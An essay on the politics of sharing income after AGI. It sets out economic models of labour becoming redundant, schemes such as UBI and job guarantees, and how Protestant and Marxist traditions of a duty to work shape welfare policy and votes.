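# Work as dignity and the politics of sharing income after AGI

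## What would have to be shared out, and what does "work as dignity" mean?

Most households of working age live on wages. Wages and other returns to work make up the labour share of national income, which in rich economies is usually between half and two thirds. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings, land and firms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), also called transformative AI, means AI that can do most paid work at least as well and as cheaply as people, with correspondingly large economic effects. Firms that can buy such AI have little reason to go on paying wages, and governments would then need another way to get output to households. Many people, political parties and legal traditions hold that income should come from work, so what to do after AGI is only partly an economic question.

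### How wages could stop carrying income

Since the Industrial Revolution, output and wages have on average grown at about the same rate. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) explains why this need not last. The cost of doing a job by machine caps the wage a person can get for it. When the cap fell in one trade, workers used to move to tasks only people could do. If machines become perfect substitutes for human labour, no such tasks remain, and the cap keeps falling as machines get cheaper. Korinek and Juelfs call labour "economically redundant" once the machine costs less than the worker needs to live on. Computing costs have roughly halved every two years. At that pace, a machine that costs $1 billion for each worker it replaces would cost $1,000 after about 40 years.

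This can happen even if some jobs remain. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that still needs one person to press the on-switch every morning. Human labour is essential there, yet the market wage for everyone else can be below subsistence. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models a similar result, in which total labour income can collapse because few jobs remain, even while average pay in those jobs holds up or rises. High pay in a few human professions would therefore be a poor guide to how most households were getting by.

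The usual reply is that new jobs have always appeared. Korinek and Juelfs cite an estimate that 63.5% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. They accept the record but point out that it comes from a period in which some tasks always needed people. They take more seriously what they call nostalgic jobs, where customers want a human even if a machine could do the work, as they may with priests or judges. Such jobs survive only if customers can tell a human from a machine, still prefer the human, and have the money to pay. Whether they have the money depends on how widely the income from machines is shared, so the sharing policy would partly decide how much human work is left.

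### A worked example

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers get 60 and capital owners 40. AGI doubles output to 200, but workers' share falls to 20%. Wages drop to 40 and capital income rises to 160. A government could aim to restore workers' income to 60, or to restore their 60% share of the larger output.

| | Before | After, no sharing | Old wage bill restored | Old share restored |
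|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Transfer to workers | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Workers' total income | 60 | 40 | 60 | 120 |
| Capital owners keep | 40 | 160 | 140 | 80 |
| Transfer as share of capital income | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 50% |

Restoring workers' old income takes an eighth of capital income and leaves the owners with three and a half times what they had before. Restoring workers' old share of total income takes half of capital income, but both groups still end up with twice their starting income. Wages in this economy fall below their old level only if the labour share drops below 30%, because at 30% the doubling of output exactly offsets the smaller share.

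This arithmetic is optimistic. It assumes that a 50% levy on capital income would not slow investment or push capital abroad. It also treats workers as a single group, although the old 60 was divided very unequally, so an equal payment to each would give low earners more than their former pay and high earners much less. Public budgets also depend on wages. If a state were funded by a 30% wage tax, its revenue would fall from 18 to 12 just as far more people needed support, which is why Korinek and Juelfs expect taxation to shift towards land, polluting activities and whatever else gains at labour's expense.

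### What AI has done to jobs so far

By late 2026 the effect of AI on American employment was visible in who got hired but hardly at all in how many people worked. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, 2026, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*). Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, treats the cut as monthly noise, noting that the share of prime-age adults in work held at 80.7%. The clearest sign of change is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no economy-wide displacement in payroll records covering millions of workers. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was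 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of their less exposed peers, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The three economists call this finding descriptive, not causal, and the gap narrows when they control for education. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Both findings can be right, since a graduate who fails to get a programming job and takes a different one still counts as employed.

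### The schemes and what they require

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test and no work condition. In *Universal Basic Income*, Rincon and Vlandas (2022) point out that this definition leaves open details such as the amount, the ages covered and the source of the money. They also distinguish UBI from a negative income tax, which pays only people below an income threshold. The idea predates worries about AI, and Van Parijs and Vanderborght, two of its best-known academic defenders, stress that their case does not depend on robots taking jobs.

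A capital dividend is a payment to each citizen from assets held in common, such as a public wealth fund. It requires no more of recipients than UBI does, but they receive the money as part-owners. Thomas Paine made a version of the argument in 1797. He reasoned that private property in land had shut most people out of something that once belonged to everyone, and that a tax on inheritance should pay them compensation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed that people own a share of the productivity AI generates, as Mureithi (2026) recounts in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*.

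Other schemes keep some tie to work. Under a job guarantee, the state promises a paid job to anyone who wants one, and the recipient has to do the work. Social Europe's *The Political-Economy Fallouts Of Universal Basic Income Schemes* describes the usual form as employing any willing person at a minimum wage, and warns of harm to existing public-sector workers and their unions. Workfare pays benefits only to people who work, train or look for work, and it need not promise them a job. A participation income, which the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed in 1996, goes to everyone who does something counted as useful, including care, study and volunteering. Officials have to decide which activities count and check that people are doing them.

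Wage insurance makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job, so it requires both an old job and a new one. A shorter working week spreads the remaining work so that everyone still works, usually with an attempt to hold weekly pay steady. Free public services provide health care, housing or transport instead of cash and generally require only residence.

### Duty, desert and benefit

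"Work as dignity" combines three separate beliefs. The first is reciprocity, the belief that people have a duty to others to work, and that an able person who lives on what others produce without contributing is taking advantage of them. The second is desert, the belief that work earns income, so people who do more or better work should have more. The third is that a job benefits the worker by providing structure, company, standing and purpose that a cheque cannot. Someone can hold any of these beliefs and reject the others. An heir who volunteers full time satisfies reciprocity while living on money she did not earn. A man paid to dig holes and fill them in gets a wage and a routine but contributes nothing to others.

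| Scheme | Reciprocity | Desert | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBI | Conflicts | Conflicts | Leaves it to the recipient |
| Capital dividend | Conflicts | Conflicts, unless common ownership is a title to income | Leaves it to the recipient |
| Participation income | Fits | Strained: same payment whatever the effort | Fits if the activity does what a job does |
| Job guarantee | Fits if the work is useful | Fits | Fits if the job is a decent one |
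| Workfare | Fits | Strained: a benefit, often below a wage | Depends on the placement |
| Wage insurance | Fits | Fits, since past pay sets the amount | Fits |
| Shorter hours | Fits | Strained if pay stays up while hours fall | Mostly fits |
| Free public services | Conflicts for able adults who do not work | Conflicts | Leaves it to the recipient |

The schemes that fit best today are the ones most vulnerable to AGI. Wage insurance tops up a worker's pay in a new job, so it only works if they can find one. A job guarantee satisfies reciprocity only while the work is useful, and once a machine could do it better for less, the guaranteed job begins to look like pointless hole-digging. Rincon and Vlandas observe that UBI departs from the principles of reciprocity and deservingness central to existing social assistance and unemployment insurance. Both principles developed when people needed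 each other's labour.

Korinek and Juelfs reach a conclusion that collides head-on with two of the beliefs. In their model a person has income *T* from outside work and needs *c₀* to survive. Once *T* covers survival, she takes a job only if her wage exceeds

*v′*(1) / *u′*(*T* − *c₀*),

which is the value of the leisure she first gives up divided by the value to her of a little more consumption. As *T* grows, extra consumption matters less to her and the wage she requires goes up. A planner who wants the greatest total welfare therefore phases out work as machines produce more, starting with the people whose labour produces least. Everyone consumes the same amount in the meantime, and the most productive people work longest for it. Someone who believes in desert will find this upside down. But the planner adds up welfare and nothing else, so reciprocity and desert never enter the calculation.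 The model can show what it would cost to honour them; it cannot show that they are mistaken.

Korinek and Juelfs do include the benefits of work in their model, as "work amenities". Some people in the model enjoy work so much that they should keep working even when they produce nothing of value. For the rest, they rely on a Gallup finding that nearly 85% of employees worldwide are not engaged at work or are actively disengaged. This suggests to them that a payment smaller than the wage would fully compensate these workers for losing their jobs. That inference seems hasty, because a bored employee may still rely on the job for company and a reason to get up, and Korinek and Juelfs themselves accept that people misjudge what work does for them. They see a case for subsidising work where people make this mistake, or where one person's work benefits others through social ties or political stability.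 Otherwise they prefer an unconditional UBI to benefits that depend on working, because anyone who likes work can carry on with it. They conjecture that society will eventually find better ways to supply what jobs now supply.

### What makes a plan feasible

Political feasibility is whether a plan could be adopted and kept, given the actors, institutions and beliefs in place. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012) call a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if we could actually bring it about. Their categorical test rules out infeasible options, and their comparative test ranks the rest. In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, Lawford-Smith (2012) bases the ranking on how probable each outcome is, given the best action open to the agent. Logic and the laws of nature are hard constraints, while economic systems, institutions and culture are soft constraints, which make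 an outcome less likely but which reformers can weaken over time.

On her account, an agent's own reluctance does not count against feasibility, but other people's reluctance does. A finance minister cannot call UBI infeasible just because she dislikes it, but voters who would vote her out for it are a real constraint on her.

De Wispelaere and Noguera (2012), in *On the Political Feasibility of Universal Basic Income*, sort the obstacles to basic income by who is involved and when. *Assessing Basic Income Feasibility*, a study of Belgian parties, sets out their scheme. Before adoption, a plan needs a coalition of identifiable actors such as parties (strategic feasibility) and acceptance by the wider public (psychological feasibility). After adoption, officials have to be able to run it (institutional feasibility) and people have to respond to it in ways that do not wreck it (behavioural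 feasibility). De Wispelaere and Noguera also warn of "cheap" support, which comes from groups without power or disappears once a party takes office. Basic income would still need defending after adoption, and De Wispelaere and Morales (2015), who consider writing it into a bill of rights, conclude that its defenders should not rely on the courts alone.

Beliefs about work can influence policy through public opinion, ruling doctrine, or existing laws and programmes. Public opinion is the most familiar route. In the Belgian project *BABEL Basic income in Belgium* (Geels and colleagues, 2025), the public was least likely to see a basic income as legitimate when it seemed to undermine norms of reciprocity. *Who's in for no strings* attributes opposition to UBI to its defining features, universality and unconditionality.

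Ruling doctrine is the official teaching of those who govern, and it can limit what officials propose whatever the public thinks. Party doctrine matters in democracies as well as in one-party states. Left-wing voters in Belgium are more favourable to basic income than right-wing ones, yet the French-speaking Socialist Party opposes it, even though Paul Magnette, who later became its leader, said in 2016 that the idea was "in the direction of history". Doctrine may not be the only reason, since the trade unions, which have historic ties to the party, also resist basic income, partly because payments to individuals could weaken the unions' bargaining position.

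Existing laws and programmes preserve a belief after people have stopped arguing about it. Workers' contributions supply a little under 60% of the money for Belgian social security, and the rules of an insurance system like this treat people as deserving benefits because they paid in. Such rules are hard to change because millions of people have built up claims under them, but they also depend on wages. If the wage bill fell by a third and contribution rates stayed the same, contributions would also fall by a third, and the Belgian system would lose roughly a fifth of its funding.

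## What does the Protestant tradition say about income without work, and does it still shape votes?

The rule that people must put something in before they take anything out is far older than social insurance. Its best-known Christian form is a line from Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, which the English Bible of 1611 renders as "if any would not work, neither should he eat". Preachers took this as a command. The author of one sermon in the Early English Printed Sermons collection joined it to the commandment to labour six days a week. The writer of an official homily against idleness, which BibleMesh quotes, complained of Thessalonians "eating other men's bread free of cost". (Lenin later put the same maxim to a different use.)

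The homily's complaint is about reciprocity, but Paul's rule covers only people who refuse to work. He did not discuss people who want work but can't find it, and Protestants have dealt with them in very different ways.

### From alms to the calling

Medieval Christians knew the verse and still gave to beggars. In *The Religious Roots of Modern Poverty Policy*, Sigrun Kahl (2005) explains that the poor needed alms and the rich needed the poor to pray for their souls. Some towns tested beggars on the Lord's Prayer and the Ten Commandments to make sure they could pray for their donors.

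Luther taught that faith alone saves, so almsgiving could not buy salvation and the prayers of the poor were worth no more than anyone else's. That left beggars with nothing special to offer in return for alms. He also raised the standing of ordinary work by treating it as a calling, a task God sets for each person, and he held that the peasant's was worth as much as the wealthy artisan's. Luther called begging blackmail and wrote that no one should live idle on the work of others. But he thought the authorities had a duty to support those in real need, and he designed a common chest for Wittenberg, to be filled by weekly collections. Lutherans did not limit this help to people who could not work. According to an Aarhus University account, one reformer's 1526 letter to Hamburg counted among the deserving those who worked but earned too little to keep a family.

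Calvin went further and made work a spiritual end. Calvinists believed that God had chosen the saved before birth and that no good deed could alter the choice. Anxious believers looked for signs that they were saved, and disciplined, successful work became the most reliable one, so poverty began to look like a mark of damnation. Kahl notes that Calvin did not draw this conclusion himself, and that he campaigned in Geneva against people who forced up prices.

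The duty to work applied to the rich as well. In *The crucifying of the world by the cross of Christ* (1658), the Puritan minister Richard Baxter wrote that "all idleness that's wilful, is sinful" and named idle gentlemen among the offenders. Twelve years later, in *The Life of Faith*, he argued that a man who works while poor and stops once rich shows that he never worked out of obedience to God. He also warned masters not to use the duty to work as a pretext for wearing out their servants. Many gentlemen of the time lived on rent. Baxter did not condemn them for having it, but he blamed them for not using their wealth and abilities to help others, as Southeastern Baptist Theological Seminary's *Old Answers to New Problems* points out.

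Baxter objected to idleness but accepted unearned income. A landowner could keep his rents if he spent his days usefully. By that standard, someone who draws a basic income while nursing a sick parent does nothing wrong, but someone who draws it and does nothing all day sins. A participation income would suit Baxter better than either UBI or workfare, because it requires service but not paid work. Some modern Protestant theologians go further and use Luther's idea of a calling to defend a basic income. If a calling is loving service to a neighbour, much unpaid activity qualifies and much paid work does not.

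### Three churches, three kinds of poor relief

Kahl's main claim is that these teachings became institutions that outlasted the theology. Lutheran city councils took over poor relief with the churches' cooperation, and the Prussian legal code later made it a general responsibility of the state. In Catholic countries, relief stayed with hospitals, religious orders and private givers. Governments there tried to force beggars to work but met resistance from the public and their own officials, and Parisians once stormed the Hôpital général, where the authorities confined the poor. In Reformed countries, such as the Netherlands, England and the United States, the typical institution was the workhouse. Kahl treats England as a hard case because its Anglican state church was less Reformed than the Dutch or American churches.

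The English poor law of 1834 is the clearest statement of the workhouse principle. Magistrates in Berkshire had begun topping up low wages from parish funds in 1795, and critics blamed such payments for making labourers idle. The reformers of 1834 wanted able-bodied people to get help only inside a workhouse, where conditions would be worse than those of the poorest independent labourer, so that any job would be preferable. This is the principle of "less eligibility", where "eligible" means desirable. Its supporters had inherited an older view of the poor, which the agricultural writer Arthur Young expressed in the eighteenth century: "the lower classes must be kept poor, or they will never be industrious". Practice was milder, because parishes found it much cheaper to support people at home than to build and run workhouses.

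Less eligibility is meant to protect the labour market by keeping support below the lowest wage. People can survive on that support only if the lowest wage is enough to live on. In the economy that Korinek and Juelfs model, the market wage falls below subsistence, so a government that followed the rule would have to set support too low to live on.

| | Do able people have to work for support? | What claim do the poor have? | Who pays? |
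|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic | Seldom in practice | None as of right; giving is the donor's moral duty | Church, orders, private donors |
| Lutheran | Yes | The authorities must provide for those in need | Common chest, later taxes |
| Reformed | Yes, ideally in a workhouse | As little as possible | Parish rates, churches, charities |
| Paine | No | Compensation owed to everyone | A national fund |

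None of the three churches held that an able person who does not work has a right to support, which is the view UBI requires. Catholics would often support such a person, but as a gift. Lutherans gave the poor a claim on the state and expected the able-bodied to work in return.

### Paine's inheritance and Anderson's two work ethics

Thomas Paine came closer with his plan to compensate people for the loss of common land. He wrote *Agrarian Justice* partly in reply to a bishop who had preached on God's wisdom in making both rich and poor. Paine answered that God made only male and female, and gave them the earth as their inheritance. He concluded that each landowner owed the community a ground-rent, which he planned to collect through an inheritance tax. He proposed to pay everyone, including the rich, £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50, and he called the payment a right, not charity.

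Paine's argument keeps more of the work ethic than it first appears to. He accepted that farmers own whatever value their labour adds to the land, and denied only that anyone had earned the land itself, since nobody made it. Someone who thinks people deserve what they produce can therefore accept Paine's dividend, provided they agree that some of the economy's wealth is nobody's product. They may well not agree in the case of AI, whose builders can say that they did make it. Apart from a lump sum at 21 and help for disabled people, Paine's plan also gave nothing to adults under 50, who would still have had to earn a living.

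The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's *How Conservatives Hijacked the Work Ethic and Turned It Against Workers* (2023), a chapter of her book *Hijacked*, treats Paine as an heir of the work ethic's pro-worker side, along with Adam Smith, John Stuart Mill and Marx. She argues that the Puritans held rich and poor to the same duty to work and honoured even the lowliest workers for fulfilling it, while later writers excused the rich but still held the poor to it. LSE's review, *Hijacked* (2023), quotes her charge that the "upper-class targets of the Puritan critique" turned the ethic into a weapon against workers. Anderson traces the anti-worker side through Malthus and the 1834 poor law to recent welfare reform, and the pro-worker side through Condorcet and Paine to social insurance and social democracy.

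The distinction is useful, but "hijacked" suggests that the early work ethic was more humane than it was. Kahl quotes Pollexfen, a seventeenth-century English writer who, well before Malthus, wanted able-bodied beggars seized and "made slaves to the public" for a term of years. The LSE reviewer makes a similar point about the progressive thinkers Anderson admires. Locke, for example, proposed in 1697 that poor children start work at age three.

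Even the pro-worker version of the ethic values work and criticises people who live on other people's labour. After AGI, it would give a government strong grounds for taxing the owners of machines once most income flows to them, but much weaker grounds for passing the money to people who do nothing. Of the writers Anderson places on the progressive side, Paine argues most directly for an unconditional payment, and his argument rests on ownership.

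### Did the ethic make Protestants work harder?

Max Weber argued in 1904 and 1905 that the Protestant idea of work as a calling had helped to create modern capitalism. In his account, believers saw steady work as a religious duty and thought it sinful to relax on the proceeds, so they saved and reinvested. Weber did not think the faith had survived, but he wrote that the duty to work haunts modern life "like the ghost of dead religious beliefs". If he was right, the ethic could still affect opinion in places where few people go to church.

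Economists first tested whether Protestantism was linked to prosperity. Becker and Woessmann (2009), in *Was Weber Wrong*, used data on 452 Prussian counties in the late nineteenth century. Richer places may have been more or less likely to turn Protestant in the first place, so they used only the variation in Protestantism explained by distance from Luther's Wittenberg, where the Reformation began. The Protestant share fell by 9.5 percentage points for every 100 kilometres from the town. They estimated that an all-Protestant county collected 0.59 marks more income tax per head than an all-Catholic one, or 29.6% of the average. But its literacy rate was also 18.9 percentage points higher, because Luther had wanted every child to be able to read the Bible. After they subtracted what literacy should have added to income, the remaining Protestant advantage was small and statistically indistinguishable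 from zero.

The literacy explanation rivals Weber's but doesn't refute it. The estimates are imprecise. With one plausible value for the return to literacy, the gap that remains after accounting for literacy could still be as large as the original one. About 94% of Prussia's Protestants were Lutherans in the early nineteenth century, so the test also provides little evidence about Calvinists, on whom Weber's argument depends most. A comment on *Was Weber Wrong* also pointed out that the literacy result leaves open whether Protestants had a distinct work ethic.

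Later work has cast doubt on both explanations. FORRT's *Was Weber Wrong*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that Edwards (2021) reproduced the published estimates exactly but challenged their robustness. Kersting, Wohnsiedler and Wolf (2020), in *Weber Revisited*, found that income, savings and literacy in Prussia differed between Germans and Poles rather than between Protestants and Catholics. Poles were mostly Catholic and lived mainly in the east, so a comparison of denominations could easily reflect the treatment of a national minority instead of religious differences.

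Prosperity is an indirect guide to attitudes. Spenkuch (2017), in *Religion and work*, studied the working lives of present-day Germans. He used the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, which let each prince choose the religion of his territory, to isolate religious differences that today's residents did not choose for themselves. Protestants earned no more per hour than Catholics but appeared to work longer hours, which is roughly what a work ethic should produce, since it concerns effort rather than skill. However, the princes' choices might have affected local life in other ways that could also influence hours. An earlier draft, *The Protestant Ethic and Work* (Spenkuch, 2011), went further, claiming that the longer hours led to higher earnings and that the data pointed to individual values. *Religion and earnings*, which also uses German data, reports a wage premium for Catholics of 4% for men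 and 3% for women, but it has no historical experiment to separate religion from other causes.

van Hoorn and Maseland (2013), in *Does a Protestant work ethic exist*, tried another route. Asking people whether they value hard work invites them to give the respectable answer, so the two economists measured how much unhappier people are when they are unemployed. Their sample was about 150,000 people in 82 societies. The loss of well-being was about twice as large for Protestants as for others. The more interesting result was about places. Unemployment hurt more in historically Protestant societies, and it did so for residents who were not Protestant themselves.

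Protestant societies are also richer on average and differ in their benefits and job markets, and any of these could change how much unemployment hurts. Still, the result suggests that the ethic works partly through what neighbours expect, which a Catholic or an atheist in Denmark feels too. People might feel it less if most of their neighbours were also out of work, but a survey taken when most adults have jobs cannot settle that.

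Researchers have not agreed on whether Protestants have a superior work ethic. A 2024 overview, Naked Capitalism's *Religion Matters for Economic Growth through Various Channels*, describes the evidence as mixed. One paper it cites traces the taste for hard work and thrift to the Cistercians, Catholic monks who lived centuries before Luther.

### Votes on either side of an old border

The best evidence on whether Protestantism still shapes votes comes from western Switzerland. In the sixteenth century the authorities imposed Reformed Protestantism on one part of a previously homogeneous region, while the neighbouring part stayed Catholic. *Beyond Work Ethic*, by Basten and Betz, compares how places close to the old border vote today in national referendums. Because people near the border did not choose their side, a sharp change in voting there is plausibly an effect of religion. Not everyone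 on the Protestant side is Protestant, so the paper scales up the change to estimate the effect of moving from a wholly Catholic to a wholly Protestant population. For example, if crossing the border raised the Protestant share by 50 percentage points and cut the vote for a proposal by 6, the estimated effect would be a cut of 12 points.

The 2012 version of the study estimated that Protestantism lowered support for proposals offering more leisure by 12 points, for redistribution by 7 and for government intervention in the economy by 6. The effect on leisure is large enough to decide a vote, since a proposal with 56% support among Catholics would get 44% among Protestants. The redistribution effect could tip only a close contest.

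Of the three results, I would put most weight on the one for leisure, which barely changed between versions of the study. In the 2011 version, which the ECB published, the effect on leisure was 13 points, but the effect on redistribution was only 3 points and the effect on intervention was 11. I would treat the redistribution effect as small and uncertain. In 2011 Basten and Betz also found no robust effect on average income, whereas the later version reports higher income per head. The study covers one border in one small country, and any other lasting difference between the two sides, in schools or local government for example, would look like an effect of religion.

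Opponents can attack UBI on two separate grounds, as pay for not working or as a transfer from rich to poor. The Swiss results suggest that a Protestant heritage strengthens the first objection more reliably than the second. A capital dividend or a free public service might therefore lose fewer votes than a shorter working week. This is an inference, though, since the study predates Switzerland's 2016 vote on a basic income.

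Surveys outside Switzerland, covering 13 European states, also found more support for redistribution among Catholics than Protestants, and in Catholic cultures than in Protestant ones. On moral questions, however, the division between the denominations seems to be fading. *Moral Politics* (Rapp, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2014) used surveys of 1,000 people after each of 13 Swiss votes on moral issues between 1992 and 2012. It found that whether people practised a religion influenced their votes, while their nominal denomination mattered much less. Those votes were not about income or work, so the findings don't contradict Basten and Betz, but they make it unlikely that voters are following instructions from their clergy.

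### What outlasts the faith

If the Protestant work ethic were still mainly a matter of belief, it should be strongest among the devout and fade as they become fewer. The findings on unemployment fit that poorly, since they depend so much on the society a person lives in. Habit explains them better, and it would also explain the longer German working hours. But it is hard to say how a habit survives for centuries after people have forgotten the reasons for it.

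Kahl argues that the Protestant tradition survives in institutions. In her account, modern social assistance, the tax-funded benefit of last resort, still differs along old religious lines. Countries with a Lutheran heritage tend to have one fairly generous national benefit and expect recipients to take part in work schemes. In France, officials put little pressure on claimants to work. Britain and the United States pay less and push people quickly into jobs, as American work requirements do. When Kahl asked a Swedish employment official about the importance of work, the official replied with a proverb, "We Swedes have Luther sitting on our shoulders".

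Each group has so few countries that many other things could produce the same pattern, and Kahl concedes that the categories are rough. At least one critic has argued that mistakes about the denominations led her to wrong results. Others, however, have reached a compatible conclusion about timing. *Religion, Class Coalitions, and Welfare States*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Societies, presents research in which Reformed Protestantism delayed and restricted social policy while the Lutheran state churches helped it along.

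One episode in Kahl's history is directly relevant to AGI. Germany and the Scandinavian countries had full employment when they created modern social assistance, and most recipients were elderly, ill or raising children. The law contained work requirements, but officials did not apply them. When long-term unemployment rose and large numbers of people who could work began to claim, governments started enforcing the requirements. They tested claimants' willingness to work, demanded work in return for benefits and cut payments to those who refused.

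The parallel is imperfect, since there were still jobs to push people towards. Scandinavian municipalities also kept guaranteeing a basic minimum to people who would not work, so the Lutheran state's duty to provide survived alongside the claimant's duty to work. A government facing AGI could draw on either duty, but it would probably have to change the work rules deliberately and early. Otherwise, officials would be requiring people to look for jobs that no longer existed.

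## What does the Marxist tradition say about income without work?

Karl Marx gave his fullest account of who should get what after capitalism in *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, notes he wrote in 1875 and never published. He was responding to the draft programme of two German workers' parties that were about to merge at Gotha. It declared labour the source of all wealth and said its proceeds belonged "undiminished with equal right to all members of society". Marx asked whether that included members who do not work. If it did, workers would not get the undiminished proceeds, and if it did not, some members of society would be denied their equal right.

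He also denied that labour was the source of all wealth. Nature contributes just as much, he wrote, and people who own nothing but their ability to work can live only with the permission of those who own the land and tools. Marx's complaint against capitalism was therefore about ownership, and it did not depend on workers having made everything. Paine had also complained about ownership, but he wanted compensation for private property, while Marx wanted to abolish private ownership of the means of production.

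### From labour certificates to need

Marx argued that a communist society would first have to set aside part of its output to replace worn-out equipment, expand production and insure against disasters. Before distributing consumer goods to individuals, it would also have to use some of them to provide for administration, schools, health services and people unable to work. He expected administration to take a smaller share as the new society developed, and schools and health services to take a larger one.

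Individuals get the rest in proportion to their work. Each worker receives a certificate for the hours they worked, less a contribution to the common funds, and exchanges it for goods that took that many hours to make. If everyone works 40 hours and society holds back a quarter of the product, each worker can draw goods that took 30 hours to make.

Marx thought this rule fairer than capitalism but still defective. A strong worker can do more and so draws more, while a worker with three children draws the same as a single one for the same work, which leaves the family poorer per head. He called the rule "bourgeois right" because it keeps the market's principle of equal exchange after private capital has gone. He thought such defects inevitable in a society that had just emerged from capitalism. An able adult who preferred not to work would get no certificate. They could still use the schools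 and hospitals, but Marx listed no fund that would feed such a person.

Marx thought society could adopt the slogan "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs!" only in a higher phase of communist society, once certain conditions were met. The division of labour would no longer tie people to one narrow occupation, and the divide between mental and physical work would be gone. Work would have become "life's prime want", not only a way to make a living. Production would have grown, together with people's own abilities, until wealth was abundant. He also assumed common ownership of the means of production, which underlies both phases.

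### Would AGI meet Marx's conditions?

The first-phase rule gives absurd results in an automated economy. Suppose machines take over the jobs of nine of the ten workers. The tenth still works 40 hours, so all the goods now take 40 hours of labour to produce. Once society has held back its quarter, that worker's certificate covers everything else. The other nine have to live on what is left of the quarter after paying for machines, administration and schools. In Korinek and Juelfs's imagined economy, the rule would entitle the person who presses the on-switch each morning to most of the goods.

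A government could stay within the first phase by holding back much more of what is produced. Marx's fund is for people "unable to work". He likened it to the poor relief of his day but did not specify that the inability had to be physical, so an official could count people whose labour no one needs. The alternative is to declare that the higher phase has arrived, and whether it has depends on how far AGI satisfies the conditions.

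Sharing income after AGI comes closest to meeting Marx's condition of abundance, although he expected output to rise because people had become more capable, and AGI could raise it while their skills decayed. His condition about the division of labour is harder to judge. Someone without a job is no longer tied to a narrow occupation, but Marx hoped that people would combine mental and manual work, not that they would stop doing either for a living.

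Whether a society could reach communism without work becoming life's prime want depends on why that was a condition. Lenin gives a practical reason in *The State and Revolution*. In the higher phase people take goods freely and work voluntarily, so the system fails unless they want to work and are very productive when they do. If machines can supply the goods without people's work, that reason no longer applies and a society could skip the condition. But Marx may also have been describing a good life. On that reading, well-supplied people who had lost their jobs and found nothing to replace them would not have reached communism.

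AGI would not by itself change who owns the means of production. Marx held that the distribution of consumer goods follows from the distribution of the means of production, which under capitalism belong to people who do not work. If private firms own the AI systems, everyone else owns only labour power that few employers want. A Marxist would see this as capitalism with the workers' bargaining power removed. Such a society might be as rich as the higher phase of communism, but it would lack the common ownership on which both the lower and higher phases depend.

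### How the first phase became law

On the eve of the October Revolution, Lenin gave the name socialism to Marx's first phase of communism. He added Paul's maxim, "He who does not work shall not eat", which is not in Marx's notes, and treated it as already achieved once the means of production belonged to everyone. The early targets he had in mind were "the sons of the wealthy" and swindlers, whom the workers would watch while keeping the accounts. Until the higher phase came, he wanted the state to employ all citizens and strictly control how much each person worked and consumed. He insisted that this factory discipline was a necessary step and not an ideal, but he also wrote that nobody could know how soon the higher phase would come, so the rule about work had no set end date.

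Stalin's government wrote the rule into Article 12 of the 1936 Constitution of the USSR, which called work "a duty and a matter of honor for every able-bodied citizen" and repeated the maxim that whoever does not work shall not eat. The article also gave the principle of socialism as "From each according to his ability, to each according to his work", replacing Marx's "needs" with "work". *The Bible and the Soviet Constitution of 1936*, from Political Theology, traces this second phrase to the New Testament too. Article 118 made guaranteed paid employment a right, and the state could demand that everyone work because it undertook to find everyone a job.

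Soviet leaders later enforced the duty to work against individuals. The Supreme Soviet of the RSFSR's *Law Against Parasites* (1961) allowed courts in the Russian republic to banish able adults for two to five years if they avoided "socially useful work". Courts could also confiscate property these people had acquired without labour and make them work where they were sent. The decree covered people who lived off unearned income from land, cars or living space, and people who held a job for appearances while running a private business. Offenders first got a warning and time to reform, but they could not appeal if a court banished them. Groups of fellow workers could also pass sentence until September 1965, subject to confirmation by the local soviet. Siegelbaum's *Anti-Parasite Law* describes the decree as an apparent about-face that the authorities presented as popular justice.

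The authorities also used the decree against dissidents, as the Institute of Modern Russia recounts. In February 1964 a court began hearing the case of Joseph Brodsky, a young poet who later won the Nobel Prize. He wrote and translated verse, so the court had to decide whether that counted as work, and it banished him for five years. Officials running a participation income would face a milder form of the same question, and Brodsky's trial is a reason to be careful about who decides it.

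In October 1961, a few months after the decree, the Communist Party adopted a programme that promised to largely build communism by 1980. The work rules stayed in place after that deadline passed. Even after the Soviet Union ended, Russian officials discussed taxing able-bodied people without official jobs, as Berdy (2016) reported with some disbelief in *Soviet-Era 'Parasites' Return to Today's Russian*.

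### China's version

The maxim that those who do not work shall not eat also appeared in China's 1975 constitution. The current constitution, available in English as the Constitute Project's *China (People's Republic of) 1982 (rev. 2018)*, omits it but keeps the rest of the doctrine. Article 6 retains "to each according to his work". Article 42 makes work a right and "the glorious duty of every able-bodied citizen". Article 45 gives citizens a right to material help when they are old, ill or disabled, which matches Marx's fund for people unable to work.

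Article 6 also makes a large exception for the "primary stage of socialism", in which China expects to remain for a long time. During this stage, distribution according to work is dominant but other modes coexist with it. This wording allows profits, rents and interest, and Article 13 protects lawful private property. When Communist leaders wanted markets, they found a way to accept income from capital, which the tradition had condemned most fiercely. Leaders who wanted to pay people without jobs could also appeal to "a variety of modes of distribution", or announce that the primary stage was over.

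Xi Jinping has discouraged that idea. In an August 2021 speech on "common prosperity", the party's goal of narrowing the gap between rich and poor, he told officials to "steer clear of the idleness-breeding trap of welfarism", according to the English version, *Making Solid Progress Toward Common Prosperity* (2022). Caixin's translation, *Full Text* (2021), also describes a trap that encourages laziness. Xi also warned against "lying flat", Chinese slang for opting out of competition and doing the minimum.

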